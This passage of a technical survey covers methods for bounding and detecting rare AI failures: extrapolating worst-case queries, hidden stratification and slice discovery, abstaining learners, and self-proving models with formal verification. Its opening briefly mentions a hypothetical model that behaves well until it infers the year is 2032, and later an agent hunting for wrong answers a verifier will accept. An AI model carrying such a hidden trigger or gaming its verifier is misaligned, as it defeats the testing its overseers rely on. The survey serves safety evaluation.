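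Despite these results, Wu and Hilton see promise in methods that do not have to find an example. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write documents that trigger this change in behavior, but someone who understood the model's internal workings might still find the condition that causes it. Using a model's internal workings in this way is so far a hope, since the experiments used only the last layer.

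All these methods require an exact definition of the event. A developer can specify "the next token is *tree*", but to specify "the excess loss is at least 0.5 nats" they would need the reference probability for every query.

### Extrapolating to a larger deployment

Jones and colleagues forecast rare failures in a large deployment by extrapolating from the ten worst queries in a test. For each query, they convert the probability p that the model produces a specified harmful output into a score, −ln(−ln p). They assume that among the worst queries this score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries.

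Suppose the worst query in 100 typically has a p of 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 0.001. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the worst query in 100,000 has a p of about 0.02. A user who repeated that query 50 times would be more likely than not to see the harmful output.

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 or more. They compared the method with fitting a log-normal distribution to −ln p over all the test queries. The table shows their average errors converted into factors.

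| Forecast | Line through the ten worst queries | Log-normal fit to all queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest p of any query | 50 times too high or low | 250 times |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 queries) | 20 times | 320 times |

The log-normal fit did much worse because it extrapolated from typical queries to extreme ones. It also underestimated the highest p 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the ten worst queries.

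Ten queries are a small sample for a forecast, and the results depend on which ones are in the test. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, although real attackers adapt their queries to the model. Even an accurate forecast of the highest p does not identify the query that will have it.

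## Finding the groups of inputs on which a model fails

To fix or avoid failures, a developer needs to know what the failing queries have in common. If a predictor fails mainly on schedules that close two valves at once, the operator can send those schedules to an engineer. Researchers call such a coherent group of inputs a slice. Many important slices have no label in the data.

### Hidden stratification in medical images

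Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues gave the first full statement of the problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). A dataset has hidden stratification when it contains unrecognised subsets of cases that can affect a model's training, its measured performance and the patients it serves. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour, and a test that uses only this label gives one performance figure for all of them.

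They measured the effect in three collections of X-rays.

| Task | Measure | Overall | Weaker subclass | Stronger subclass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hip fracture | Share detected | 98.1% | Subtle fractures, 90.0% | Moderately displaced, 100% |
| Abnormal bones and joints | AUC | 0.91 | Degenerative disease, 0.76 | Metal implants, 0.98 |
| Collapsed lung | AUC | 0.87 | No chest drain, 0.77 | Chest drain, 0.94 |

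AUC is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

The collapsed-lung result is the most worrying because the model did much worse on untreated cases, which are the life-threatening ones. In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs already had a chest drain, the usual treatment. A hospital that saw only the overall figure could have bought a detector that works best on patients who have already been diagnosed.

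Error rates on small slices are also hard to measure. The hip-fracture model missed about 12 of 643 fractures. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but about a third of the misses. But there were only 38 subtle fractures, so a 95% interval for the true miss rate on them runs from about 3% to 25%.

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in a fuller version under the same title, studied the causes using CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 20 broad classes of five subclasses each. A network trained only on the broad classes could be more than 30 percentage points less accurate on a class's worst subclass than on the whole class. When they shuffled the subclass labels, the variance between subclasses fell by 66% on average, so chance doesn't explain most of the variance. Removing three-quarters of the dolphin images from training lowered accuracy from 69% to 65% on marine mammals as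 a whole and from 78% to 64% on dolphins.

Other researchers have also found the chest-drain problem. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet, a well-known X-ray classifier, did poorly on collapsed lungs without tubes, whatever their size. But the problem isn't inevitable. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, which appears on the website of the medical AI company Harrison.ai, reports results for a network with more comprehensive training. Its AUC was 0.981 for simple collapsed lungs and 0.997 for the more dangerous tension type, and it was not significantly worse in any subgroup tested. These results are good evidence about those subgroups, but someone had to identify the subgroups before they could be tested.

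### Three ways to look for weak slices

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three approaches. In schema completion, experts write a fuller list of subclasses and label the test data accordingly. This directly measures the model's performance on every listed subclass, but not on those the experts leave out. New treatments or diseases can also make the list obsolete.

In error auditing, a person looks through the model's mistakes for patterns. A radiologist found the chest-drain problem by noticing that many of the missed collapsed lungs had no drain. An audit needs no list of subclasses, but it depends on what the auditor can recognise, and a rare subclass may produce too few mistakes for a pattern to show.

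The third approach uses an algorithm to propose groups for a person to review. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied k-means clustering, which groups nearby points, to the model's internal representation of each image, then compared clusters with high and low error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error one, a difference a reviewer would probably notice. Among bone and joint images, the model performed worst on degenerative disease, but the method almost entirely missed this subclass, which made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one.

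### How Domino discovers slices

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, state the problem formally. The input is a trained classifier and a set of labelled examples. There are some true slices, on each of which the classifier does worse than on other examples by more than a chosen margin. A discovery method must return a set of functions ψ, each of which marks every example as inside or outside a group. It succeeds if, for every true slice S, at least one of these functions satisfies

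P(x is in S, given that ψ marks x) > β

where β is a chosen level of precision. This condition doesn't require the function to find the whole slice. A function that marks ten X-rays without drains and overlooks a thousand others still succeeds.

Domino works in three steps:

1. Embed each input as a list of numbers, using a model such as CLIP that places images and text in the same space. A photograph of a dog then lies close to the words "a dog".
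2. Fit a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping clusters. Each cluster j has its own normal distribution of embeddings z, and its own frequencies of true labels y and predictions ŷ. The method chooses the clusters that maximise the sum over examples of ln Σⱼ P(j) P(z | j) [P(y | j) P(ŷ | j)]^γ. A larger γ gives clusters whose members share the same kind of error, at some cost to how similar they look.
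3. Describe each cluster by averaging its embeddings, subtracting the average for its most common class, and finding the phrase that best matches the difference.

For example, if a bird detector relies on blue sky, step 2 can group images of empty sky that the detector labels "bird", and step 3 might return the word "sky".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 settings built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with at least one known weak slice. Some slices were rare in training, some lacked a feature that usually accompanied the right answer (correlation slices), and some had many wrong labels. Domino identified 36% of the slices, about 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. On photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. For correlation slices in photographs,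 sorting examples by true label and prediction worked better than Domino's mixture model.

Later methods do better on parts of this benchmark. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports higher precision than Domino for all three types of slice on the 886 public settings. However, the ranking of methods depends on the test. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on models trained to have known weaknesses, the methods' success varied with the number of weaknesses and the features that defined them. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to evaluate these methods.

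### What people conclude from a slice

A slice, or group of inputs, is useful only if someone can turn it into a correct statement about the model. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students and a model that detects objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of images and, for each group, described a kind of image on which the model did badly. The researchers then collected new images that matched each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below the average for that object.

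Of the 180 descriptions, 136 could be checked. Those descriptions were correct 73% of the time for groups from Domino, 49% for groups from PlaneSpot, another method, and 35% for random collections of errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random collections was statistically significant.

Descriptions that fit their slices well were no more likely to be correct. Among descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images shown, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of slices from the two methods. The three students who viewed a given slice all described the same kind of image only 25% of the time.

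As an explanation, Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms favour errors, so they can select the failures within a concept and leave out the successes. Suppose a predictor is wrong on 2% of all proposals, including 2% of those for night-time schedules. In a test with 10,000 night-time proposals, it would be wrong on about 200 of them. An algorithm could put 20 of these errors in one slice, with a 100% error rate and an obvious theme, even though the predictor is no worse at night. The operator might then needlessly stop using the predictor at night.

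The remedy is to test the model on all the examples that fit a concept. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) makes this easier by using a language model to label every example in a dataset by any criterion the user states. For example, a developer may suspect that a toxicity filter misjudges comments about Muslims. A search for "Muslim" and "Islam" would miss a comment that mentions only Saudi Arabia, but a language model can include it.

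Other recent tools build in some of this checking. *ProbeLLM* (2026) tests language models and pairs failures at the edge of a cluster with the most similar questions the model got right, so that the description covers where the failure stops. *GH-ESD* (2025) generates hypotheses about failures in object detection, links them to regions of the image and then tests them statistically.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *CB-SLICE*: a description from a separate language model may have little to do with why the audited model failed. They use concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" and then derive a diagnosis from those predictions alone. Their method finds the concepts that change the model's answer most when altered, clusters the model's errors by its scores for those concepts, and explains each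 cluster by the concepts that most affect membership. It recovered known biases better than Domino and other methods, but it works only with concept bottleneck models and can describe failures only in terms of the concepts the model predicts.

### How many test queries a slice needs

Suppose a predictor fails on 2% of queries in general but on 20% of a slice that makes up a fraction p of queries. A random test of n queries contains about np from the slice. How large must n be for the developer to tell that the slice is worse?

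If a developer names a slice before the test, 14 test queries from it are enough to use a simple rule, which flags the slice if two or more of them fail. The rule has a 3% chance of flagging a slice that fails at the general rate and an 80% chance of flagging one that fails at the higher rate. If the slice makes up a fraction p of all queries, getting 14 queries from it takes about 14/p random queries, or 1,400 for a slice of 1%.

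A developer who searches many slices needs stronger evidence for each one. Among 1,000 slices with no real problem, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 50. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of slices. The table gives the exact binomial results for an 80% chance of detection.

| Slices searched | Failures needed to flag a slice | Queries needed from the slice | Test size, p = 1% | Test size, p = 0.1% | Test size, one in a million |
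| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 14 | 1,400 | 14,000 | 14 million |
| 1,000 | 7 | 44 | 4,400 | 44,000 | 44 million |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 72 | 7,200 | 72,000 | 72 million |

Searching a million slices instead of one requires only about five times as many test inputs, because the chance of a false alarm falls roughly exponentially as the required number of failures rises. The main obstacle is rarity, since a slice that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many test inputs.

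The number of queries a developer needs also depends on the size of the gap. If the slice fails 5% of the time instead of 20%, the developer needs more than 200 queries from it, even without a search. Fewer are enough when the error is severe. In the valve example, the predictor returns 0.05 and the true probability of harm is 0.5. Five recorded outcomes from a slice of such queries are enough there, because two or more cases of harm would be unlikely if 0.05 were right.

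These figures assume that queries are independent and that the developer can count the slices. Counting is difficult for a method like Domino, which can draw its clusters anywhere in the embedding space. Developers usually solve this by finding slices in one part of the data and testing them on another. If they test only one slice on the second part, 14 queries from that slice are again enough, but the first part must also be large enough for the method to find the right slice.

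### An audit of a language model

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) shows how these limits affect a real audit. Its procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. For each property, it compares the error rates on examples with and without it, then repeats the comparison after shuffling the property among the examples to see how large a gap arises by chance. Any property whose gap stands out from the shuffled ones must also show a gap of at least 10 points, in the same direction, on separate data.

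A JANUS audit of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, used an artificial task with 160 questions in which the model had to find a code by looking things up in linked tables. JANUS confirmed that the model's error rate was 65% when the final part of the search took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. It also confirmed five other patterns, four of which involved the same long chains of lookups.

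JANUS confirmed no groups in samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks. In the smaller sample, where the overall error rate was 51%, SliceLine, a search method without this check, had found a group with a 93% error rate. That group combined three properties, and the 41 available properties form about 85,000 such groups, so some will have very high error rates by chance. In a related analysis of the same sample, one property had a gap of 36 points in the first half of the data but only 5 in the second.

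However, the empty result is weak evidence that the model has no such patterns. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes in which one property, shared by half of the questions, raised the error rate. When it raised the rate by 15 points, JANUS confirmed the pattern only 4% to 10% of the time. For JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time, the increase had to be about 37 points in one benchmark's configuration and 47 in the other's.

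They also give an approximate formula for the number of examples needed in the second part of the data:

n ≥ z²/(δ − c)² × [(f + δ)(1 − f − δ)/π + f(1 − f)/(1 − π)]

Here f is the error rate outside the slice, δ is the true gap, c is the smallest gap the auditor will report, and π is the slice's share of examples. For an 80% chance of passing, z is 0.84. With f = 40%, δ = 15 points and c = 10 points, n is about 280 if the slice contains half the examples and about 7,100 if it contains 1%. The real audits had 60 to 80 examples.

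### Features missing from the embedding

More data won't help if the method can't represent what the failures have in common. Suppose a predictor misreads every pipe number that ends in 7, which affects 10% of queries. The developer clusters the queries with an embedding that captures their topic but not their digits, and the last digit is unrelated to the topic. Then 10% of the queries in each cluster have a number ending in 7, so every cluster has the same failure rate, however many queries the developer tests.

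A method such as Domino also uses the true labels and predictions, so it can still gather the failures into one group. But the failures' embeddings resemble those of other queries with the same answer, so the group has no theme to describe, and the developer can't tell which new queries belong to it.

Eyuboglu and colleagues found signs of this problem in their benchmark. When they clustered photographs using the audited model's internal activations instead of CLIP's, precision fell by nearly 15 points. The drop was much smaller for correlation slices, probably because a model that relies on a feature has to represent it.

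In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) trained chest X-ray classifiers with planted weaknesses. They then ran Domino's clustering on embeddings of the images, the doctors' reports, the scan's metadata or combinations of these. The table gives the average share of the best slice's top ten examples that had the planted weakness.

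| Information used | Spurious correlation | Rare slice | Noisy labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| All errors, without clustering | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Metadata was the best source for the rare slice, because that slice consisted of side-view X-rays and the metadata recorded the view. It was the worst source for noisy labels, where more than half the runs produced no valid slice. A developer who doesn't know what the failure is can't tell which source to use.

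Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that networks learn to ignore irrelevant details such as scanner noise, even though those details can still cause errors. They cluster X-rays by a profile of how much fine and coarse detail each contains, regardless of what the image shows. The classifier's AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same sizes, sometimes nearly twice as much. The classifier often did much worse on images with unusual profiles, but in one hospital's data it did better on them. The method can miss failures that depend on where something appears in the image, because the profile discards position.

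*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks by which models pass or fail them, instead of embedding the inputs. With 2,664 tasks and 18 language models, this predicted failures with an AUC of 0.88. The approach could reveal a shared weakness that no text embedding captures, but it seems less suited to a failure that only one model has, because the other models' results would not show it.

Using several methods helps because each explores different inputs. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trained a model to ask questions that another model would get wrong. This method found 126 failures, while the best alternative found 109, and it covered 11 skills that none of the alternatives had explored. A developer who had run only the alternatives would have had no evidence about those skills.

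### What to believe after an empty search

The less likely a search is to detect a weak slice, the less an empty result should lower a developer's belief that one exists. Suppose the search never raises a false alarm, and the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular kind of weak slice exists. If the search would detect such a slice with probability s, the chance that one exists after an empty result is (1 − s)/(2 − s).

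For s = 80%, the chance falls from 50% to 17%. For s = 36%, Domino's success rate on its own benchmark, the chance falls only to 39%. For s = 4%, as in the smallest of the JANUS simulations, it is still 49%. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs could give users a false sense of security.

The value of s depends on the slice. With 100,000 random test queries and 1,000 slices to check, the developer has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a slice that makes up 0.044% of queries and on which the model fails 20% of the time, if that slice is among the 1,000. For a slice that makes up one in a million queries, s is close to zero.

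If the developer already knows which kinds of input are dangerous, testing those separately takes much less work. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to identify relevant subsets of their test data and evaluate each one separately, which it describes as an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. As with coverage guarantees for groups fixed in advance, the test cases don't have to come from random queries. A utility could itself write 14 test cases about contamination, though they would have to resemble the questions that operators ask.

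## Guarantees for a single answer through abstention or proof

Searches for weak slices miss the rarest failures, but a system that can abstain doesn't need a complete list of its weaknesses. If it answers only when it can establish that the answer is right, each answer has its own guarantee, and the system abstains on queries it can't handle instead of answering them wrongly. It can establish that an answer is right by ruling out every alternative that fits the data, or by attaching a proof that someone else can check.

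### Answering only where all hypotheses agree

Learning theorists have defined such systems in several ways:

- **Reliable learning** (Rivest and Sloan, 1988) requires a learner to make no errors on new queries and to abstain on only a few of them.
- **Perfect selective classification** (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) pairs a classifier with the set of queries it answers. The pair is perfect if the classifier makes no errors on that set. Its coverage is the probability that a random query belongs to the set.
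- **"Knows what it knows" learning** (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops the query distribution. Queries arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. The learner must either answer to within a set tolerance or say that it doesn't know, in which case it then observes the outcome. With high probability, all its answers must be accurate and the number of abstentions must stay below a fixed limit.

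The same mechanism underlies all three. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, answers a query when they all agree, and abstains otherwise. If one of the hypotheses is true, the data never eliminate it, so any unanimous answer is right. A learner that never errs can't answer more queries than this, because if two remaining hypotheses disagree on a query, either could be the true one.

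For example, suppose a pipe holds at every pressure below some threshold and bursts at every pressure above it. In past tests, the highest pressure at which it held was 5.8 bar, and the lowest at which it burst was 6.3 bar. Every threshold between these values fits the data. With any of them, the pipe will hold at 5 bar and burst at 7, so the learner answers those queries. Whether it holds at 6 bar depends on the threshold, so the learner abstains.

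The learner abstains only if the new pressure is the highest of the n + 1 pressures below the threshold or the lowest above it. If the n tests and the new query come from the same continuous distribution, each case has probability at most 1/(n + 1), so the abstention rate is at most 2/(n + 1) on average, or 0.2% for 999 tests. This limit depends on the query distribution. If operators begin to ask only about pressures near 6 bar, the learner may abstain every time, but every answer it gives will still be right.

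An adversary who can choose any pressure can keep picking one inside the gap, so the number of abstentions has no limit. If there are only 1,000 possible thresholds, each abstention eliminates at least one, so there can be at most 999. A cooperative tester who always picked the middle of the gap would need only ten tests to find the threshold.

### The realizability premise

These guarantees assume realizability, which means that some hypothesis in the learner's family is right about every query. The simple version also assumes that the data contain no errors.

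Suppose the pipe also resonates and bursts between 4.00 and 4.01 bar. No single threshold describes this pipe, but past tests probably missed such a narrow band. If they did, all the remaining thresholds give the same wrong prediction, that the pipe will hold at 4.005 bar. Test results can't confirm realizability, but they can refute it, for example if the pipe bursts at 4.005 bar and holds at 5.

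A narrow family makes the premise hard to believe, but a learner with a wider one rarely answers. For example, a developer could choose a family in which the pipe bursts within some unknown interval of pressures. If the pipe has never burst in a test, the data still allow it to burst in a small interval around any untested pressure, so the learner has to abstain on every untested pressure. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1990 result by Kivinen that reliable learning can require exponentially many examples even for rectangles under a uniform distribution. Large neural networks are even more flexible. If a network can fit the data while giving any chosen answer to a new query, the weight settings that fit the data never all agree on a new query, and the learner always abstains.

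### Arbitrary test queries

Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this problem by tolerating a small rate of errors and by using the new queries themselves, without their answers. Their learner receives n labelled examples from one distribution and n unlabelled test queries. An adversary who has seen the trained classifier may choose the test queries. The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that fits every labelled example.
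2. Look for another classifier in the family that agrees with h on every labelled example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction r of the test queries, counting only those it has not yet rejected.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, and repeat step 2 until no such classifier exists.

Each round removes more than a fraction r of the test queries, so there are at most 1/r rounds. When the search ends, h's remaining errors cover at most a fraction r of the test queries, because otherwise the true function would be a classifier of the kind that step 2 looks for and the search would have continued. Rejectron never abstains on a labelled example, so it rarely abstains on new queries from the same distribution.

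For a family with VC dimension d, both rates have the same limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test queries that Rejectron answers wrongly and the share of ordinary queries on which it abstains are each at most

√((2d/n) log₂(2n)) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, so with 100,000 examples and δ = 5%, the limit is 2.7%. With the same number of examples and the same δ, the limit is 59% for a family with a VC dimension of 1,001, such as flat boundaries in 1,000 dimensions. Reducing it to 1% takes about 600 million labelled examples and as many test queries. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families no method can improve on the √(d/n) rate by more than a constant factor.

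The abstention limit covers only queries from the old distribution, because a learner may have to abstain on most queries of a new kind. But if the new distribution's density is never more than 20 times the old one's, a learner that abstains on 1% of old queries will abstain on at most 20% of new ones.

These are still limits on rates, so an error rate of 2.7% allows about 2,700 wrong answers among 100,000 test queries. Suppose h wrongly predicts that the resonating pipe will hold at 4.005 bar, and an attacker submits that query 5,000 times. A classifier that differs from h only near 4.005 bar then disagrees with it on 5% of the test queries, so Rejectron abstains on those queries. If the attacker submits the query only once, the disagreement is too small to trigger abstention, and Rejectron returns the wrong answer.

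Lowering r would catch rarer errors but increase abstentions, whose limit is roughly d/(nr). Ruling out even a single error requires r to be below 1/n, which makes the limit on abstentions vacuous. The method also assumes realizability. If the best classifier in the family is wrong on 1% of queries, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of 10%.

### Predicting pairs of answers

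A predictor's own probabilities do not show when it should abstain, because even a calibrated 0.5 can mean either that each proposal has an even chance of being harmful or that half the proposals are certainly harmful and the rest certainly harmless.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) separates these cases by training a model on pairs of independent answers to the same query. The model predicts the first answer, then predicts the second with the first as an extra input. If the first answer improves the second prediction, the model was missing something, because the extra input wouldn't help if its probabilities were already right.

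Let q be the model's probability for an answer, and q₂ its probability for the same answer after it has received that answer once. The estimated variance of the true probability around q is

V = q(q₂ − q)

If every query has an even chance of causing harm, q₂ is still 0.5 and V is zero. If half the queries are certain to cause harm and the rest are certain not to, a harmful first outcome means the second will be harmful too. Then q₂ is 1 and V is 0.25, which equals the mean squared gap between 0.5 and the true probabilities of 0 and 1. Once the model is trained, calculating V doesn't require a second real answer.

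Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any β between 0 and 1, q differs from the true probability by at least √(V/β) on at most a fraction β of queries. For example, if V is 0.0005, q differs from the true probability by 0.1 or more on at most 5% of the queries with that value.

The theorem assumes that the pair predictions are calibrated. This means that, across all queries for which the model returns the same set of pair probabilities, the predicted probability of each pair of answers equals the average product of the two answers' true probabilities. Both the premise and the conclusion are therefore about averages over a group. If the model returns 0.05 for the whole group, one query in a thousand could have a true probability of 0.75 while V is only about 0.0005, so an operator with that query would see a low V despite a badly wrong answer.

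For yes-or-no questions, Johnson and colleagues also give a version without the calibration premise. It corrects V using a separate set of queries, each with two observed outcomes. Barber's limit on the length of confidence intervals assumes one outcome per query, so it doesn't apply here. Johnson and colleagues point out that the failure rate is still an aggregate over queries, since the interval for a particular query either contains the true probability or doesn't.

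In an experiment on photographs that people label differently, the best pair model estimated its total squared error at 0.054, against a true value of 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks estimated its own at 0.014, when the true value was 0.053. Another model learned to make statements about the digits of π. For a digit it had not learned, it gave "Sure, that's six" a probability of 0.8%, which rose to 3.2% after it received that answer. The ratio q/q₂ was only 0.25, and a calibrated model can produce false statements with that ratio up to 75% of the time. The ratio can't exceed 1 in a calibrated model, but in rare cases it exceeded 10,000 for malformed answers, so calibration can fail on unusual text.

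The method also needs two independent answers to each training query, which historical records rarely contain. Two engineers could each give a judgement, but the model would then learn how engineers answer, including any mistakes they share.

### Answers with a proof

When the right answer can be calculated, a system can sometimes establish it without assuming realizability. In *Frequency of Correctness versus Average Polynomial Time and Generalized Juntas*, Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008) study algorithms that label each answer "definitely" or "maybe". The "definitely" answers are always right, and the share of "maybe" answers shrinks to zero as inputs get longer. They prove that every problem solvable in polynomial time on average over uniformly random inputs has an efficient algorithm of this kind. In their construction, the "maybe" share for inputs of length n is at most n/(n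 + 1)², or about 1% at n = 99.

The user of such an algorithm still has to trust the program that adds the labels. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, instead train a model to convince a separate verifier. The verifier is a fixed, efficient program that may ask the model questions and use random numbers before it accepts or rejects an answer. It has to satisfy two conditions:

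- **Completeness:** an honest prover exists that can always convince the verifier of the right answer, whatever the input.
- **Soundness:** for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can convince the verifier with probability above a small number s.

In the experiment, the model finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 212 and 60, the answer is 4 and the proof is the pair 2 and −7. The verifier checks that 4 divides both inputs and that 2 × 212 − 7 × 60 = 4. Any number that divides both inputs also divides the left-hand side, so no common divisor can be larger than 4. No pair can prove a wrong answer, so s is zero.

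Amit and colleagues call a model β-Self-Proving if the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β on a random input. The model is then right with probability at least β − s, where s is the soundness error, the highest probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer. β is an average over inputs, so it can fall if the queries change. Soundness depends only on the verifier and covers every input, so it still holds if training goes badly or an attacker chooses the query. A model with a β of 96% may fail to prove any answer about a rare subject, but an operator who relies only on accepted answers would then get no answer instead of a wrong one.

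Soundness also limits the damage an agent can do by searching for a wrong answer that the verifier will accept. If s is one in a trillion, an agent that submits a million attempted proofs of wrong answers has at most a one in a million chance of getting any of them accepted. By contrast, a search over a million candidates could easily find a learned predictor's worst error.

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. Transcript learning trains the model to reproduce accepted proofs, with or without the intermediate steps of the calculation. Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback has the model write its own proofs and reinforces only those the verifier accepts, so the model must already write an acceptable proof occasionally. They tested both methods on a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, using inputs of up to 10,000.

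| Training | Right answers | Proved answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained only on answers was right slightly more often, but a user can't tell which 0.2% of its answers are wrong. The model trained on plain transcripts gave the right answer without a valid proof 38.5% of the time, so a user who insists on proof would discard many good answers. Adding intermediate steps to the transcripts reduced that figure to 2.6%. Each model works with only one verifier, and Amit and colleagues leave a model that can satisfy many verifiers to future work.

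The guarantee weakens if the verifier is a learned model. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses language models as verifiers and notes that they may miss flawed arguments or reject good ones when a subject is near the limit of their ability. It therefore tests whether their verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones, and does not claim formal soundness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory assumes a verifier that carries out every check exactly.

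### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Machine-checked proofs now cover some practical software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running programs on many generated inputs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover inputs under 64 MB and show that the tested programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could cover only a negligible share of them.

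Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines. That is far too long for a person to read, but nobody has to, because a small program checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that proofs are therefore an especially good use of language models, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. The proof work also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

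The guarantee covers only the 239 chosen entry points and depends on a formal model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. A library that never crashes can still return the wrong result. People have to decide which properties matter and state them correctly, and the checker can't detect mistakes in either step.

Researchers can also prove facts about a learned model's behaviour on one input. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) follow the likely continuations of a model's output and add up the probability of those that satisfy a requirement. They treat the probability of the remaining paths as unknown, which gives a certified interval for the probability that the model's output meets the requirement. In one case, a model that plans manufacturing steps had 100% test accuracy when it always chose the likeliest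 next step, but it still gave more than 9% of its probability to other plans. Because these proofs concern only the model's behaviour, a proof that a predictor returns 0.05 for a query would not show that 0.05 is correct.

### Which questions have a checkable proof

Amit and colleagues note that every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. Mathematical proofs can be very long and still be checkable. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof that Claude wrote in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. But a proof about the physical world has to start from assumptions that may be false.

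| Question | What a proof can establish | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is 4 the greatest common divisor of 212 and 60? | The answer | Nothing |
| Does this schedule ever close valves 3 and 7 together? | The answer, from the text of the schedule | Whether the equipment follows the schedule |
| Will the pressure stay below 6 bar? | That it will in a hydraulic model, for any demand within stated limits | Whether the real network and demand match the model |
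| Will the change harm anyone? | That the answer follows from stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions are true |

The last question has no complete proof because two towns could have identical records when only one has a corroded pipe that will poison people if the valves change. The claim that the change will harm no one is then true in one town and false in the other. A verifier with only the records has the same information in both cases, and a prover can send it the same messages. If the verifier accepts the true claim, it must also accept the false one, so it can't be both complete and sound. Inspecting the pipe might help, but more computation would not.

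A forecast of 0.05 is even harder to check, because a single outcome is compatible with almost any probability and is known only after the decision. A prover could in principle prove the value of a posterior given a fixed dataset, such as the one in the Scientist AI proposal, but the required calculation is generally intractable.

Developers can sometimes prove part of the answer to a question about harm and leave the rest to the predictor. For example, a proof might show that the new schedule keeps every pipe below 6 bar if demand stays within certain limits. The predictor then has to estimate only whether demand will stay within those limits and whether the pipes can withstand 6 bar. Those are still forecasts, but the same questions come up for many schedules, so developers can collect more outcomes to test the forecasts against.

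## What the Scientist AI proposal guarantees for each query

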